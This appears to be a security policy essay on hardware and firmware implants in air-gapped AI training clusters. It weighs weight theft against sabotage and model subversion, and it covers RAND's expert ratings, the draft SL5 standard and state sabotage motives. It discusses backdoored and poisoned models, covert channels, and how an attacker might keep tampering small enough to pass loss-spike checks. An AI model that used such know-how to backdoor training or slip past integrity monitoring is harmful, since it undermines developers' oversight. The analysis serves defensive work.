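# Hardware and firmware implants in air-gapped AI clusters: theft, sabotage and the integrity of training

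## What an air gap blocks and what still comes through it

An air-gapped AI cluster is a group of computers that trains or runs AI models and has no network connection to the outside world. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of industrial plants have long isolated computers this way to keep remote attackers out. AI developers usually most need to protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, would place all work on the most sensitive models behind an air gap.

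An air gap blocks only network traffic. The servers, chips, cables and pumps inside the building came from suppliers, and any of them could have arrived with a hardware or firmware implant.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as a separation in which two systems have no physical connection and data passes between them only when a person moves it, for example by carrying a disk across a room from one computer to the other. Vendors sometimes use the term more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* includes "logical" air gaps, in which encryption and access rules separate systems on the same network. Data can still cross a shared network if the rules fail, so the strict sense is the useful one for an isolated cluster, which should have no network connection to outside networks.

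### The parts of a training cluster

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example of a large cluster. The company trained its language model Beam for 21.9 days on 6,144 graphics processing units (GPUs). It did not isolate the cluster and copied training data in from cloud storage, but an isolated cluster would need much the same equipment.

GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic of training. Fast memory beside each chip holds that GPU's share of the model and the intermediate results, so whatever controls a GPU can read or change the numbers that make up the model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that several components on a GPU board typically run their own firmware, the low-level software inside a device that runs before or beneath the operating system.

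Host processors, the server's ordinary CPUs, run the operating system, start the training program and send work and data to the GPUs. They can access the server's main memory and drives and, in most set-ups, much of what passes to and from the GPUs. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a server with eight GPUs, two Intel processors, sixteen Samsung memory modules, eight network cards and eight Micron drives. Those 42 parts, which exclude the motherboard, fans and power supplies, come from at least four manufacturers.

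The motherboard also holds another, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor and firmware, and it keeps working when the server is off. Administrators use BMCs to manage thousands of machines remotely. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, a BMC can change a server's startup settings, install firmware, control how the machine boots, and collect temperatures, power draw and fan speeds. It does all this independently of the operating system, so security software on the main processors may be unable to see what it does.

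Network cards carry data between a server and the rest of the cluster. Training clusters often have one card for every GPU, and the cards can read and write GPU memory without going through the host processor. Petrie and Aarne point out that NVIDIA also supports such access for other companies' devices. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode shields the GPU's work from the rest of the server, and the version they examined blocks such access. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. It handles traffic and storage for the server, so data may pass through the DPU before reaching the server's own software.

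Several networks connect the servers. In the racks that Reflection used, very fast links join 72 GPUs, and each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others. Slower links, at 400 gigabits a second per GPU, connect the racks. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar rack with three separate networks leading out of it. A backend network carries traffic between GPUs in different racks; a frontend network leads to storage and, in an ordinary data centre, to the internet; and a management network serves the BMCs. Air-gapping the site cuts the internet connection and any outside line into the management network. All three networks still operate inside the site, as do their switches, which also have firmware.

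Storage servers hold the training data and the saved copies of the model, so a fault or a tampered device there could affect all of them.

The cluster also depends on its physical plant. A rack of 72 current GPUs gives off so much heat that it needs liquid flowing directly over plates on the chips, along with pumps, valves, sensors and controllers to run them. Transformers, backup batteries and power distribution units feed the racks, and building control systems manage the air, the doors and the fire suppression. None of this equipment normally handles model data, but it can stop the work. Reflection AI reports several power events that made its entire fleet unusable.

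All of these parts serve one repeated operation, the training step. The GPUs take a batch of text, and the model predicts each next word or word fragment (the forward pass). The training program measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss), then works backwards through the model to calculate the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each weight (the backward pass). Different GPUs work on different parts of the batch, so they combine their gradients over the networks. The optimizer then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is *new weight = old weight − η × gradient*, where η, the learning rate, is a small number; practical optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Every so often the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, the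 optimizer's records and the run's position in the data, so that a crash loses hours of work rather than weeks. Reflection saved one every 250 steps in the main phase of Beam's training. Each took up 7.7 terabytes, of which the 501 billion weights alone, at two bytes each, would account for about one. If a wrong value has entered the weights unnoticed, the checkpoint saves it too, and restoring the checkpoint restores the wrong value.

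### What crosses the gap

Equipment keeps arriving after the cluster opens. Reflection's training run was interrupted and recovered 103 times in 21.9 days, about once every five hours. Many of those interruptions needed no new hardware, since repairs ranged from restarting software to handing the machine to the vendor. The company kept two of the 18 servers in each rack as spares. A stock of spares can postpone the next delivery to an isolated site, but the spares come from the same suppliers as the rest of the equipment.

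Reflection tested each repaired or newly added server for two to two and a half hours, stressing the GPUs, the processor and the connections between them. Such a test catches parts that fail under load, but it would probably miss an implant in a server that works normally.

Firmware updates also have to come in, because vendors use them to fix faults and close security holes. Mismatched firmware was one of the causes of failure that Reflection recorded. An operator who refuses all updates keeps every flaw the equipment arrived with, but accepting an update means trusting whoever wrote, signed and delivered it. Behind an air gap, the operator can at least hold an update back and examine it first, though the examination might miss a problem.

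Training data is the largest import. Beam's main training phase used 23.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), much of it from the public web, where strangers can plant text in the hope that a developer will collect it. Thiergart and colleagues consider reliably detecting planted text an unsolved research problem. Such text remains a danger even if none of the site's hardware has been tampered with.

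Staff, cleaners, electricians, and technicians from the companies that made the equipment cross the air gap every day. They may bring in tools, laptops and replacement parts. An isolated site probably relies on visiting technicians more than a connected one does, because vendors cannot log in remotely to diagnose faults.

Some things also leave the site. Failed parts go back to the manufacturer for repair or credit unless the operator destroys them, and a failed drive may still hold sensitive data. The servers in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, for example, keep datasets and checkpoints on local drives. Finished models also leave if the developer wants customers to use them elsewhere, and Reflection even published Beam's weights. A developer who keeps the weights inside still has to release some of the model's output for the model to be useful to anyone outside.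 If someone has altered a model during training, the developer carries the alteration out with it.

### Implants and the ways in

An implant is malicious hardware, or a malicious change to firmware, hidden inside equipment that otherwise looks and works as it should. Implants are one kind of supply chain attack. *Supply Chain Attack Patterns*, a catalogue by Reed, Miller and Popick for the US Defense Department, includes the malicious insertion of hardware, firmware, ordinary software and system data. The official US definition, in the glossary entry *supply chain attack* from NIST, the national standards agency, covers attacks at any point in a system's life that aim to take or manipulate data, to disrupt or manipulate operations, or to gain a means of doing so later. An implant of that last kind is pre-positioned, meaning that the attacker puts it in place before the equipment enters the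 isolated site, for later use.

The earliest opportunity is the design stage, when an engineer, or an outside firm that supplies a ready-made block of circuitry, could alter the plans and so change every chip made from them. At the factory, someone with access to the production process could alter the chips themselves, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who does this can install backdoors that bypass all other protections. During assembly, when contractors mount chips on boards, load the first firmware and build the servers, an attacker could add or swap a part. During shipping, someone could intercept a crate, open it and close it again. After installation, the opportunities are repairs, when a technician handles the machine or fits a replacement, and firmware updates.

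Across these stages, an attacker who can reach more machines generally has less control over which ones. A change to a chip's design may spread to thousands of buyers, but the attacker cannot easily know which units will end up in the target cluster or how its operators will configure them. Someone who intercepts a shipment knows where it is going but can tamper with only as many machines as time allows. Firmware updates partly avoid this trade-off, since one altered file can reach every machine of a given model at a known site.

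Hardware and firmware implants also differ in how an attacker installs them and how a defender might remove them. A hardware implant is a physical object or an altered circuit, so an attacker needs access to the part or to the process that makes it. It stays in place even if the defender wipes the machine and reinstalls all its software. A firmware implant is code that an attacker can copy onto many devices without opening any of them, and an X-ray of the board would not show it. Reloading clean firmware may remove it, unless the altered firmware controls the reloading.

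Manufacturers try to keep out unauthorized firmware with Secure Boot, which checks a cryptographic signature at startup and runs only code that the manufacturer has signed. Some devices also refuse older firmware versions, so that an attacker cannot bring back a flaw that an update has fixed. An attacker must therefore obtain the signing key, win over someone who has it, or bypass the check. Petrie and Aarne note that physical interference at startup can defeat the check on devices that lack protection against such interference.

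An ordinary vulnerability is a mistake in a design or a program that does nothing until somebody exploits it. An attacker may use one to install an implant, and flaws of the sort that NVIDIA has found in BMC firmware could serve that purpose. A known flaw is less dangerous behind an air gap than on a connected network because attackers can't reach it remotely, but a dishonest technician or an implant already inside may be able to. A designer may also introduce a flaw on purpose. Petrie and Aarne consider a state that helps to design a security device and works subtle weaknesses into it, which they expect would be very hard for others to guard against. A deliberate weakness fits the definition of an implant, though an inspector who found it might never be able to prove the intent.

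### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers commonly sort the harm an attack can do by three properties. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and it is lost when somebody copies the weights from a training run. Integrity means that data and systems stay unaltered. It is lost if a tampered device changes gradients on their way between GPUs, so that the finished model is less accurate or contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Availability means that systems keep working, and it is lost when a power failure halts the cluster mid-run, whether somebody caused the failure or a breaker tripped.

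A loss of availability is usually noticed, even if its cause is hard to find. When network cards failed during Reflection's runs, jobs often hung without an error message until a timer shut them down. A loss of integrity can be much harder to notice, because the run continues and produces a model. Reflection's engineers watched for sudden jumps in the training loss and gradients as signs that new hardware was corrupting data. This is a sensible check for accidental corruption, but an attacker who knows about it has a reason to keep any change small.

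Shirey draws a related distinction between a passive attack, which gathers information from a system without altering it, and an active attack, which alters the system or the way it works. Copying weights is passive in this sense, while corrupting or stopping a run is active. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, believe that attackers on AI systems are moving towards active aims such as slowing a system down or making its answers less accurate. This is best read as informed opinion, since they base it on examples and their own experience at Sandia, a US national laboratory, and give no count of attacks.

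A thief can't use a model's weights until a copy leaves the building, and an air gap removes the easiest way to get one out. An implant can spoil a training run without sending anything out. Does isolation therefore leave implants better suited to sabotage and tampering than to theft? And how well does an air gap protect the integrity of a training run, as well as the secrecy of its weights?

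## The argument that isolation leaves implants fit for sabotage rather than theft

The case for expecting sabotage behind an air gap rests on what theft and sabotage each require:

1. Stealing a model takes a path out of the site that can carry a large amount of data.
2. An air gap removes the ordinary path, the network connection.
3. Spoiling or altering a training run takes no path out.
4. So an implant already inside the site keeps its power to do harm after losing most of its power to steal.

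This argument is mostly right, but each step holds in a narrower sense than it first appears. The conclusion also leaves open whether anyone would use an implant for sabotage.

### Testing the steps

The weights of a large model are bulky. Those of Reflection AI's Beam take up about a terabyte, and a thief who stole only a tenth of them would not have a working model. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave the rooms that hold the weights, low enough that copying out a whole model would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs staff legitimately need to send out. Other secrets are small. A password, an encryption key or a two-page description of a new training method could leave over a very slow connection, and Thiergart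 and colleagues include research that would help a rival build a comparable model among the things to protect.

Attackers can also get data out without a network. The security company ESET (2021) compared 17 sets of malware built to reach air-gapped networks. All 17 were for espionage, and all used USB drives to carry data across the gap. In *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024), ESET again described the purpose of such attacks as always espionage. According to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, hackers took data from isolated government systems on at least three occasions.

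This record is evidence against the argument, since the attackers who got into isolated networks were there to steal, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. ESET defined air-gap malware as software with a hidden way to communicate with the attacker, so a tool that did damage and never reported back would fall outside the count. Even so, ESET noted sabotage activity in at least one case. Its researchers also rely on reports from customers' machines to discover malware, and isolated machines send none. All 17 tools attacked Windows computers, so they are limited evidence about implants in GPUs or network cards. The cases show that portable drives can defeat an air gap. A portable drive can hold a terabyte, so an isolated AI site has to control drives as strictly as cables.

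Sabotage can start from the same foothold as theft. According to a report from the US National Academies, spying on a computer and attacking it both require a vulnerability, access to that vulnerability, and a payload, the code that carries out the operation. Only the payload differs. Blocking the path by which data could leave therefore stops a payload that copies weights out, but not one that corrupts them.

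A saboteur has other needs, however. The Defense Science Board (2017), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, studied malicious parts in weapons and divided the attacker's work into four steps that together may take years: gathering intelligence on the target and its suppliers, designing the part, inserting it, and making it produce an effect. The panel noted that, for weapons too, the suppliers easiest to infiltrate give an attacker little control over where a part ends up. This trade-off may be milder for AI clusters, because a developer that orders thousands of GPUs at once is probably easier to single out than a weapons maker buying a few chips.

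An implant could do anything to a training run in a connected cluster that it could do in an air-gapped one, and its owner could also adjust it remotely. Isolation leaves implants "fit for sabotage" only in the sense that it rules out theft, and it also makes sabotage harder to direct.

Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out in an essay that a developer who protects the weights perfectly from theft must still worry about tampering. Thiergart and colleagues vary their building requirements depending on whether the operator is guarding only against theft or also against sabotage.

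### Whether a thief would turn to sabotage

An attacker who planned to steal a model but cannot get it out of the cluster may give up rather than turn to sabotage. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), stealing a model is attractive because the thief gets its capabilities without doing the research. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A state that wants a copy gains neither the capabilities nor the savings by damaging the original, and the damage would make a copy less useful if the state later found a way to take one. There is no record of what attackers do when they fail to steal a model, and the *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

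Criminals are the clearest example of attackers who would not switch from theft to sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, leave them off their list of likely tamperers because altering a model earns far less than stealing one or running ordinary ransomware. An air gap therefore removes most of the risk from criminals. States are harder to predict. Thiergart and colleagues expect rival states to want either to acquire the most advanced capabilities or to prevent others from having them, and sabotage serves the second aim.

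Sabotage also carries a greater risk of exposure than theft, because damage produces symptoms that somebody may investigate, while copying leaves the original unchanged. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), a study of covert cyber operations, Maschmeyer argues that discovery typically means failure, because the victim can then remove the intruder's access. A state that had spent years placing an implant would lose it, and might lose similar implants elsewhere once defenders knew what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne add that exposure would harm the state diplomatically and risk retaliation.

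How much this deters attackers depends on whether the victim recognises an attack. The Defense Science Board warned that a malicious part may look like a design flaw when it acts, and that its effects can be hard to distinguish from electrical or mechanical failure. One more fault would attract little attention in a training run interrupted as often as Reflection's.

Restricting an implant to spying does not guarantee safety either. Brown (2015), in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, observed that the victim of an intrusion can struggle to tell espionage from preparation for an attack, since both usually begin with secret access. A government that found a foreign implant in its country's leading AI cluster might assume it was preparation for an attack, whatever its actual purpose.

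### What the attacker loses

Isolation prevents the attacker from receiving data from the implant or sending it commands, so the attacker must decide in advance what it will do and when. The Defense Science Board noted that an event or a signal could trigger a malicious component, but the attacker has to choose that event long before knowing what the cluster will be doing.

Because no results leave the cluster, the attacker can't tell whether the implant worked, whether a technician has replaced the part, or whether the defenders have found the implant and are studying it.

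Being unable to update an implant matters more in an AI cluster than in many other targets. The Defense Science Board worried about weapons partly because their configurations stay the same for very long periods, which gives an attacker time to learn them. A cluster's hardware may also stay for years, but the developer can change the training software from week to week. An implant designed around last year's software may do nothing, or do something conspicuous. Implants in equipment whose job rarely changes, such as a pump or a power supply, don't have this problem.

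Finally, the attacker doesn't know which model is running. A large cluster may run small experiments, tests and repeated attempts as well as the run that matters. If an implant acts during a throwaway experiment, the attacker risks exposure and gains nothing.

Attackers have worked under some of these handicaps. About half of the tools that ESET compared could only send data out, so their makers could not give them new instructions. But those spies still received their results, which a saboteur behind a complete air gap would not. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5 Command and Control Capabilities* describes an early version of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as autonomous because it had to spread on isolated networks, though someone could still bring in an update on a USB key. Operating without outside contact can also help malware avoid detection. Langner, a security consultant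 who analysed Stuxnet, said that the early version did not contact servers on the internet, and that the later version was easy to detect because it did.

Maschmeyer's theory suggests that sabotage could still go wrong for the attacker. He argues that in covert operations, an attacker who seeks more speed, intensity (how severe and widespread the effects are) or control tends to lose some of the other two. Hackers control only the parts of a system that they understand, and the system may react to manipulation in ways they did not foresee. His evidence is a study of five disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, none of them against an AI cluster. Healey (2022) objects that this pessimism about cyber operations ignores several key factors. Even if Healey is right about cyber operations in general, an attacker has little control over an implant that nobody can contact.

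The attacker may still get some evidence of the implant's effects. The press may report a long outage, and a late product launch may hint at one. If the developer sells access to the finished model, the attacker can buy access and test the model. The attacker can't do this if the developer keeps the model for internal research, which is the main case that Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

### Four aims and their need for feedback

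Sabotage in the broad sense covers several aims, and the lack of communication with the outside hinders some more than others. The ratings below come from reasoning about each aim, since nobody has measured the effect.

| Aim | What the attacker must know beforehand | What the attacker cannot do without feedback | Need for feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping work | Which equipment the site depends on | Confirm the damage, unless news of it gets out | Low |
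| Slowing work | How much delay and failure the operators consider normal | Tell whether the delay is large enough to matter | Low to moderate |
| Degrading a model | How training responds to errors, and what the operators monitor | Adjust damage that is too small to matter or large enough to notice | Moderate to high |
| Subverting a model | The model's design, its training and its likely use | Check that the intended behaviour took hold and survived later training | High |

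An attacker can stop work by causing almost any serious failure. Slowing work takes more care, because the operators must keep attributing the trouble to bad luck. Banerjee and Aarne exclude attacks that slow training from their study but call them quite plausible, especially in an intense race between the United States and China.

Some sabotage has the narrower aim of degrading the model. Banerjee and Aarne think defenders can detect this fairly easily, because a degraded model scores worse on tests. Random changes to the weights also sharply raise the loss, which defenders can notice by comparing it with the loss recorded at earlier checkpoints. In his own essay, Banerjee is less confident. He suspects that developers in a hurry may skip the comparison, and he notes that some damage might leave test scores unchanged and still harm real use. The comparison also requires an undamaged checkpoint,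 which does not exist if a device has been introducing small errors since the first training step.

Cryptographic checks help less during training than after it. An operator can compare the hash of a finished model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with the hash of the copy in use. During training, the weights legitimately change at every step, so there is no stable hash to compare against, as Banerjee and Aarne point out.

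Subversion is the most demanding aim for an attacker because the model has to learn a particular behaviour, keep it through the rest of training, and show it in circumstances the attacker can exploit. Banerjee and Aarne rank subversion as harder than sabotage, and they consider poisoned training data the main route to both. Planting such data doesn't require an implant, so an attacker seeking subversion may have little use for tampered hardware.

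Banerjee and Aarne also worry about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it for the real one. An air gap hinders this for the same reason it hinders theft: someone has to get the replacement, which may be as large as the original, across the gap.

The argument that isolated implants are still fit for sabotage is therefore strongest for sabotage that stops or slows work. An implant that can halt a cluster without outside help may be unable to make the model trained there serve the attacker.

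### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these considerations combine. Suppose that an implant is already in place and that its owner will use it once, either to steal or to sabotage. The developer's expected loss is:

*P(theft attempt) × P(theft succeeds) × cost of theft + P(sabotage attempt) × P(sabotage succeeds) × cost of sabotage*

Suppose that on a connected cluster the chance of attempted theft is 80%, the chance of attempted sabotage is 20%, and either attempt succeeds half the time. The developer loses 100 units from a successful theft and 60 from successful sabotage. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 units from theft plus 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 from sabotage, or 46 in all.

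If the developer then installs an air gap, the chance that theft succeeds drops to 2%, and the chance that sabotage succeeds drops to 40% because the implant's owner can no longer direct it. The overall effect depends on what a would-be thief does next.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Loss from theft | Loss from sabotage | Total | Sabotage's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected; sabotage costs 60 | 40 | 6 | 46 | 13% |
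| Air gap; thieves still try to steal | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 75% |
| Air gap; all thieves switch to sabotage | 0 | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Connected; sabotage costs 120 | 40 | 12 | 52 | 23% |
| Air gap; all thieves switch; sabotage costs 120 | 0 | 48 | 48 | 100% |

If thieves keep trying to steal, the air gap removes most of the expected loss. Sabotage accounts for three quarters of what remains, although the expected loss from sabotage also falls slightly. If all the thieves switch to sabotage, the total expected loss still falls by about half when an act of sabotage causes a loss of 60. When it causes a loss of 120, the total falls only from 52 to 48, because losses from sabotage largely replace losses from theft.

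If every thief switches to sabotage, the total could even rise once sabotage costs more than about 133 units, the point where 0.4 × cost equals 40 + 0.1 × cost. If only half of them switch, the cost would have to exceed 280 units. An air gap can therefore leave a developer worse off without giving the implant any new ability, but only if many attackers switch and sabotage hurts the developer much more than theft would.

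That combination seems unlikely for most kinds of sabotage. A halted run delays the developer and requires repairs. A subverted model in wide use might well do more harm than a stolen one, but subversion is also the kind of sabotage most hindered by the lack of feedback. If a successful subversion did 200 units of harm and each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the expected loss would be 10 units even if every attacker tried it.

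The example also understates the benefit of the air gap. It leaves out remote hackers without implants, whom the air gap shuts out entirely. And on a connected cluster, an attacker could steal the model and then sabotage the next training run.

### Insiders and covert channels

An insider can restore much of the communication that an air gap blocks. In the rarer cases where ESET found no internet-connected computer involved in the attack, the signs suggested that a collaborator on site prepared the USB drive, ran the malware, collected the stolen data and passed in further commands. At an AI site, such a person could carry out weights. They could also tell a saboteur which model is running and whether the last attempt worked, which would make the subtler aims of sabotage more realistic.

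An engineer who already has access to the weights may not need an implant to steal them. An implant is more useful to someone who can enter the building but has no account on the machines, such as a visiting repair technician. Thiergart and colleagues would require the highest level of vetting for anyone who enters the protected areas unescorted, and would still require a second person to be present. These rules make it harder for an insider to act alone, but two people watching a technician replace a part may not know what the part contains.

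The other exception is a covert channel, which passes information through something not meant to carry it, such as heat, sound or radio emissions. Researchers have demonstrated many of these, at widely varying speeds, but as of 2021 ESET had found no confirmed use of one in a real attack. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from the research institute MIRI, considers the hardest case, in which a state hides hardware inside servers and expects even a trained inspector to miss it. MIRI argues that defence becomes far cheaper if the defender tolerates leaks at low rates.

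Tolerating a slow leak is reasonable if the concern is theft of weights, because a terabyte would take about 250 years to send at one kilobit per second. But a hundred-character message reporting that the implant is working, and on which model, would take less than a second and could give a saboteur most of the feedback that isolation would otherwise block.

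## What security experts and draft standards judge likely

No one has published a count of attacks on isolated AI clusters, so estimates of their likelihood come mainly from professionals who attack or defend computer systems. The US research organisation RAND collected such opinions in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and later work on protecting AI developers has borrowed the report's terms.

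RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security staff, security specialists from industry, employees of leading AI companies and two experts on insider threats. It used the interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 ways to steal a model's weights. A method made the list if RAND found a successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that remain secret.

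RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Amateurs are at the bottom, and criminal syndicates and insiders are in the middle. The fourth class is a standard operation by a leading state agency, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. The fifth is a top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Each class has a matching security level, so a system at Security Level 5 (SL5) should plausibly withstand most top-priority operations.

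The experts rated how likely a single operation in each class would be to succeed with each method. These are the ratings that matter most for an isolated cluster:

| Method | Criminal syndicate or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising services or equipment the developer uses | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Compromising AI-specific supplies, including GPUs | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
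| Direct physical access to sensitive machines | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Reading stray signals such as radio emissions or power use | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

RAND estimates that a standard state operation would probably succeed through a supplier and probably fail to get into an air-gapped network. This fits the worry about implants, since the cluster's own operator would carry a tampered machine across the gap. But RAND assumed different victims for the two ratings. Its default was an average technology company with basic security, and it added a particular defence, such as an air gap, only when rating a method meant to defeat that defence. The supplier ratings therefore apply to a poorly defended company, not an SL5 site.

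"Services and equipment" is also a very broad category, which includes operating systems, chat programs and office printers as well as GPUs. Most of RAND's examples are breaches of software or online services. The rating of over 80% covers this whole category, and nobody has published a separate estimate of the chance that a state could get a hardware implant into an isolated cluster.

The experts disagreed most about the methods in this table. Their views on supply chains, physical access and air-gapped networks varied widely, and they disagreed more about what capable states could do than about what lesser attackers could do. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and each published rating is RAND's rounded judgement of where opinion centred. The experts were just as divided about defences. Some thought RAND's third level would stop anyone, while others thought no system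 could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

The ratings may be too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states, though outsiders can't check this. One expert also said that unintended communication with the internet occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that should have had no connection to it, so air gaps may isolate systems less well in practice than they are designed to.

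RAND studied only theft. It excluded the poisoning of training data and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to stealing the weights. The ratings are still relevant to sabotage, because both kinds of attack can start from the same foothold. They suggest how easily a state might get a compromised product into a developer's systems, but not whether the product could spoil a training run or whether the state would want it to.

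### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has begun turning RAND's top security level into detailed requirements. It developed its draft standard (Thiergart and colleagues) in workshops with government specialists, data centre operators and security engineers from AI companies. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features.

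Thiergart and colleagues plan for the attacker in RAND's top class, with the same 1,000 people and $1 billion. These figures set the strength of attack that the defences should withstand. They are not a forecast that such an attack will come, or independent confirmation of RAND's figures.

The air-gapped network in the draft can span several sites, joined by encrypted links. It contains "weight enclaves", more isolated areas that hold the most sensitive models and the machines that train and run them. Each enclave must be in a single building, and only tested and signed code may run there. Researchers, and AI models doing research, run their experiments elsewhere on the air-gapped network.

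This layout protects integrity as well as secrecy. The GPUs and other AI chips (accelerators) must be able to block the host processor from their memory, and must encrypt the data they send each other in a way that makes any change detectable. If the encryption worked as intended, a tampered switch or cable between two accelerators could still drop or delay the gradients passing through it, but could not alter them undetected.

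None of this works unless the accelerators themselves are trustworthy. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to write security features into contracts before the chip's design is final. On delivery, the buyer would then test a sample of the chips to confirm that these features work, for example that a chip rejects unsigned firmware. Such tests would catch a broken security feature but could easily miss an implant hidden in a chip whose security features work.

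Sampling is also weak against an attacker who has tampered with only a few units. If 5 accelerators in an order of 6,000 carry an implant and the developer tests 60 at random, the chance that the sample includes any of the five is about 5%. Thiergart and colleagues also call for physical inspection of critical hardware, including X-rays, before first use and periodically afterwards, but they don't say what share of the machines to inspect.

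For most other supply-chain measures, the draft refers readers to existing NIST guidance. It requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but relies on other government rules and the operator's own policies for startup checks on other components, including BMCs and network cards. Those rules may be adequate, but the draft adds nothing to them for these components, which an attacker might find easier to alter than a GPU.

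Many of the detailed requirements still concern theft. For example, the rules on code running on accelerators aim to prevent a compromised host from combining approved operations to extract secrets. They control which program runs, but the draft does not require a check that the hardware has done the program's arithmetic correctly. Thiergart and colleagues intend the building rules to differ if the operator also fears sabotage, but they have not yet specified which rules apply in each case.

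An appendix lists open questions. Its two supply-chain questions are about screening data for malicious content, and neither mentions hardware implants. Power and cooling appear only in a question about how far to separate the systems that serve different secure areas. An early draft will have gaps, but these suggest that its writers have so far worked out the defence against theft in more detail than the defence against sabotage.

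### Poisoned data or tampered hardware

Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* starts from tampering rather than theft. It is a policy analysis based on published research and their own assessments, without an expert survey or numerical ratings. They rank poisoned training data first, but acknowledge that an attacker who plants text on the public web can't control whether it survives filtering or has the intended effect. An insider who can alter the smaller, private datasets used late in training has more control.

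They give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because these are easier to detect, but their examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, are crude. They do not consider a device that looks faulty and makes small errors throughout a run. Their ranking also leaves out attacks that slow training, although they consider these attacks plausible. It does not compare poisoning or changes to the weights with hardware implants, so it is little help in judging how likely implants are.

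### Would a state sabotage a rival's AI project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known case that states would sabotage each other's AI projects. They argue that a state that seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI should expect sabotage by its rivals, ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. They think this threat could deter every side from trying to seize such a lead, and call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

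In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said she expects each advance in AI to speed up the next once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. She argued that even a short delay could then make the leading project lose its lead permanently, and that if two countries were level at that point, each would have a much stronger reason to sabotage the other. Covert sabotage, she added, might at first only make a project underperform and waste resources. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, so she is arguing for defences that her own group designs.

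Critics of the deterrence theory doubt that a state could tell when a rival was close enough to a decisive lead to justify an attack, or that sabotage would set the rival back for long. Implants are also poorly suited to deterrence, because the rival has to believe the threat without being able to find the implant. A state could say that it is able to sabotage its rival and keep the details secret, but the rival would then have a reason to search its own equipment.

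Banerjee and Aarne consider state sabotage of AI unlikely at the capability levels of early 2026, because they see no urgent race between the United States and China and do not think AI is yet essential to developing weapons. But states have historically sabotaged military technology and critical infrastructure, and Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to come to resemble both. They therefore differ from Thiergart mainly over how soon states will have a strong motive. Because hardware takes years to design, buy and install, developers have to choose their suppliers before they know which view is right.

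Thiergart also warned that stolen research secrets would help a rival plan better-informed sabotage. This matters for an isolated site because a saboteur who can't contact an implant needs to know in advance how the cluster works. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research methods, found that such knowledge is harder to contain than weights because it also exists in documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer's careless remark at a conference could therefore help a saboteur even if the air gap keeps the weights inside.

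### Whether anyone will adopt the requirements

Some security practitioners object that developers will never adopt requirements this strict. RAND's outline of SL5 would limit hardware to what the developer makes itself or buys from "an extremely reliable source". AI servers contain parts from many manufacturers, and no AI developer makes them all. Thiergart conceded in her talk that there is no time to bring the supply chain back to the United States, and argued for other controls to compensate. The draft standard calls for a variety of suppliers only "where feasible".

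Competition makes adoption harder still. According to an Institute for Progress (IFP) essay by members of the team behind the RAND report, a company that spends heavily on security loses ground to rivals that don't. The company also bears only part of the harm from an attack. For example, a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime doesn't affect the company's peacetime profits. IFP therefore wants the US government to map the AI supply chain down to shipping routes, consider lists of trusted suppliers, and help build highly secure data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

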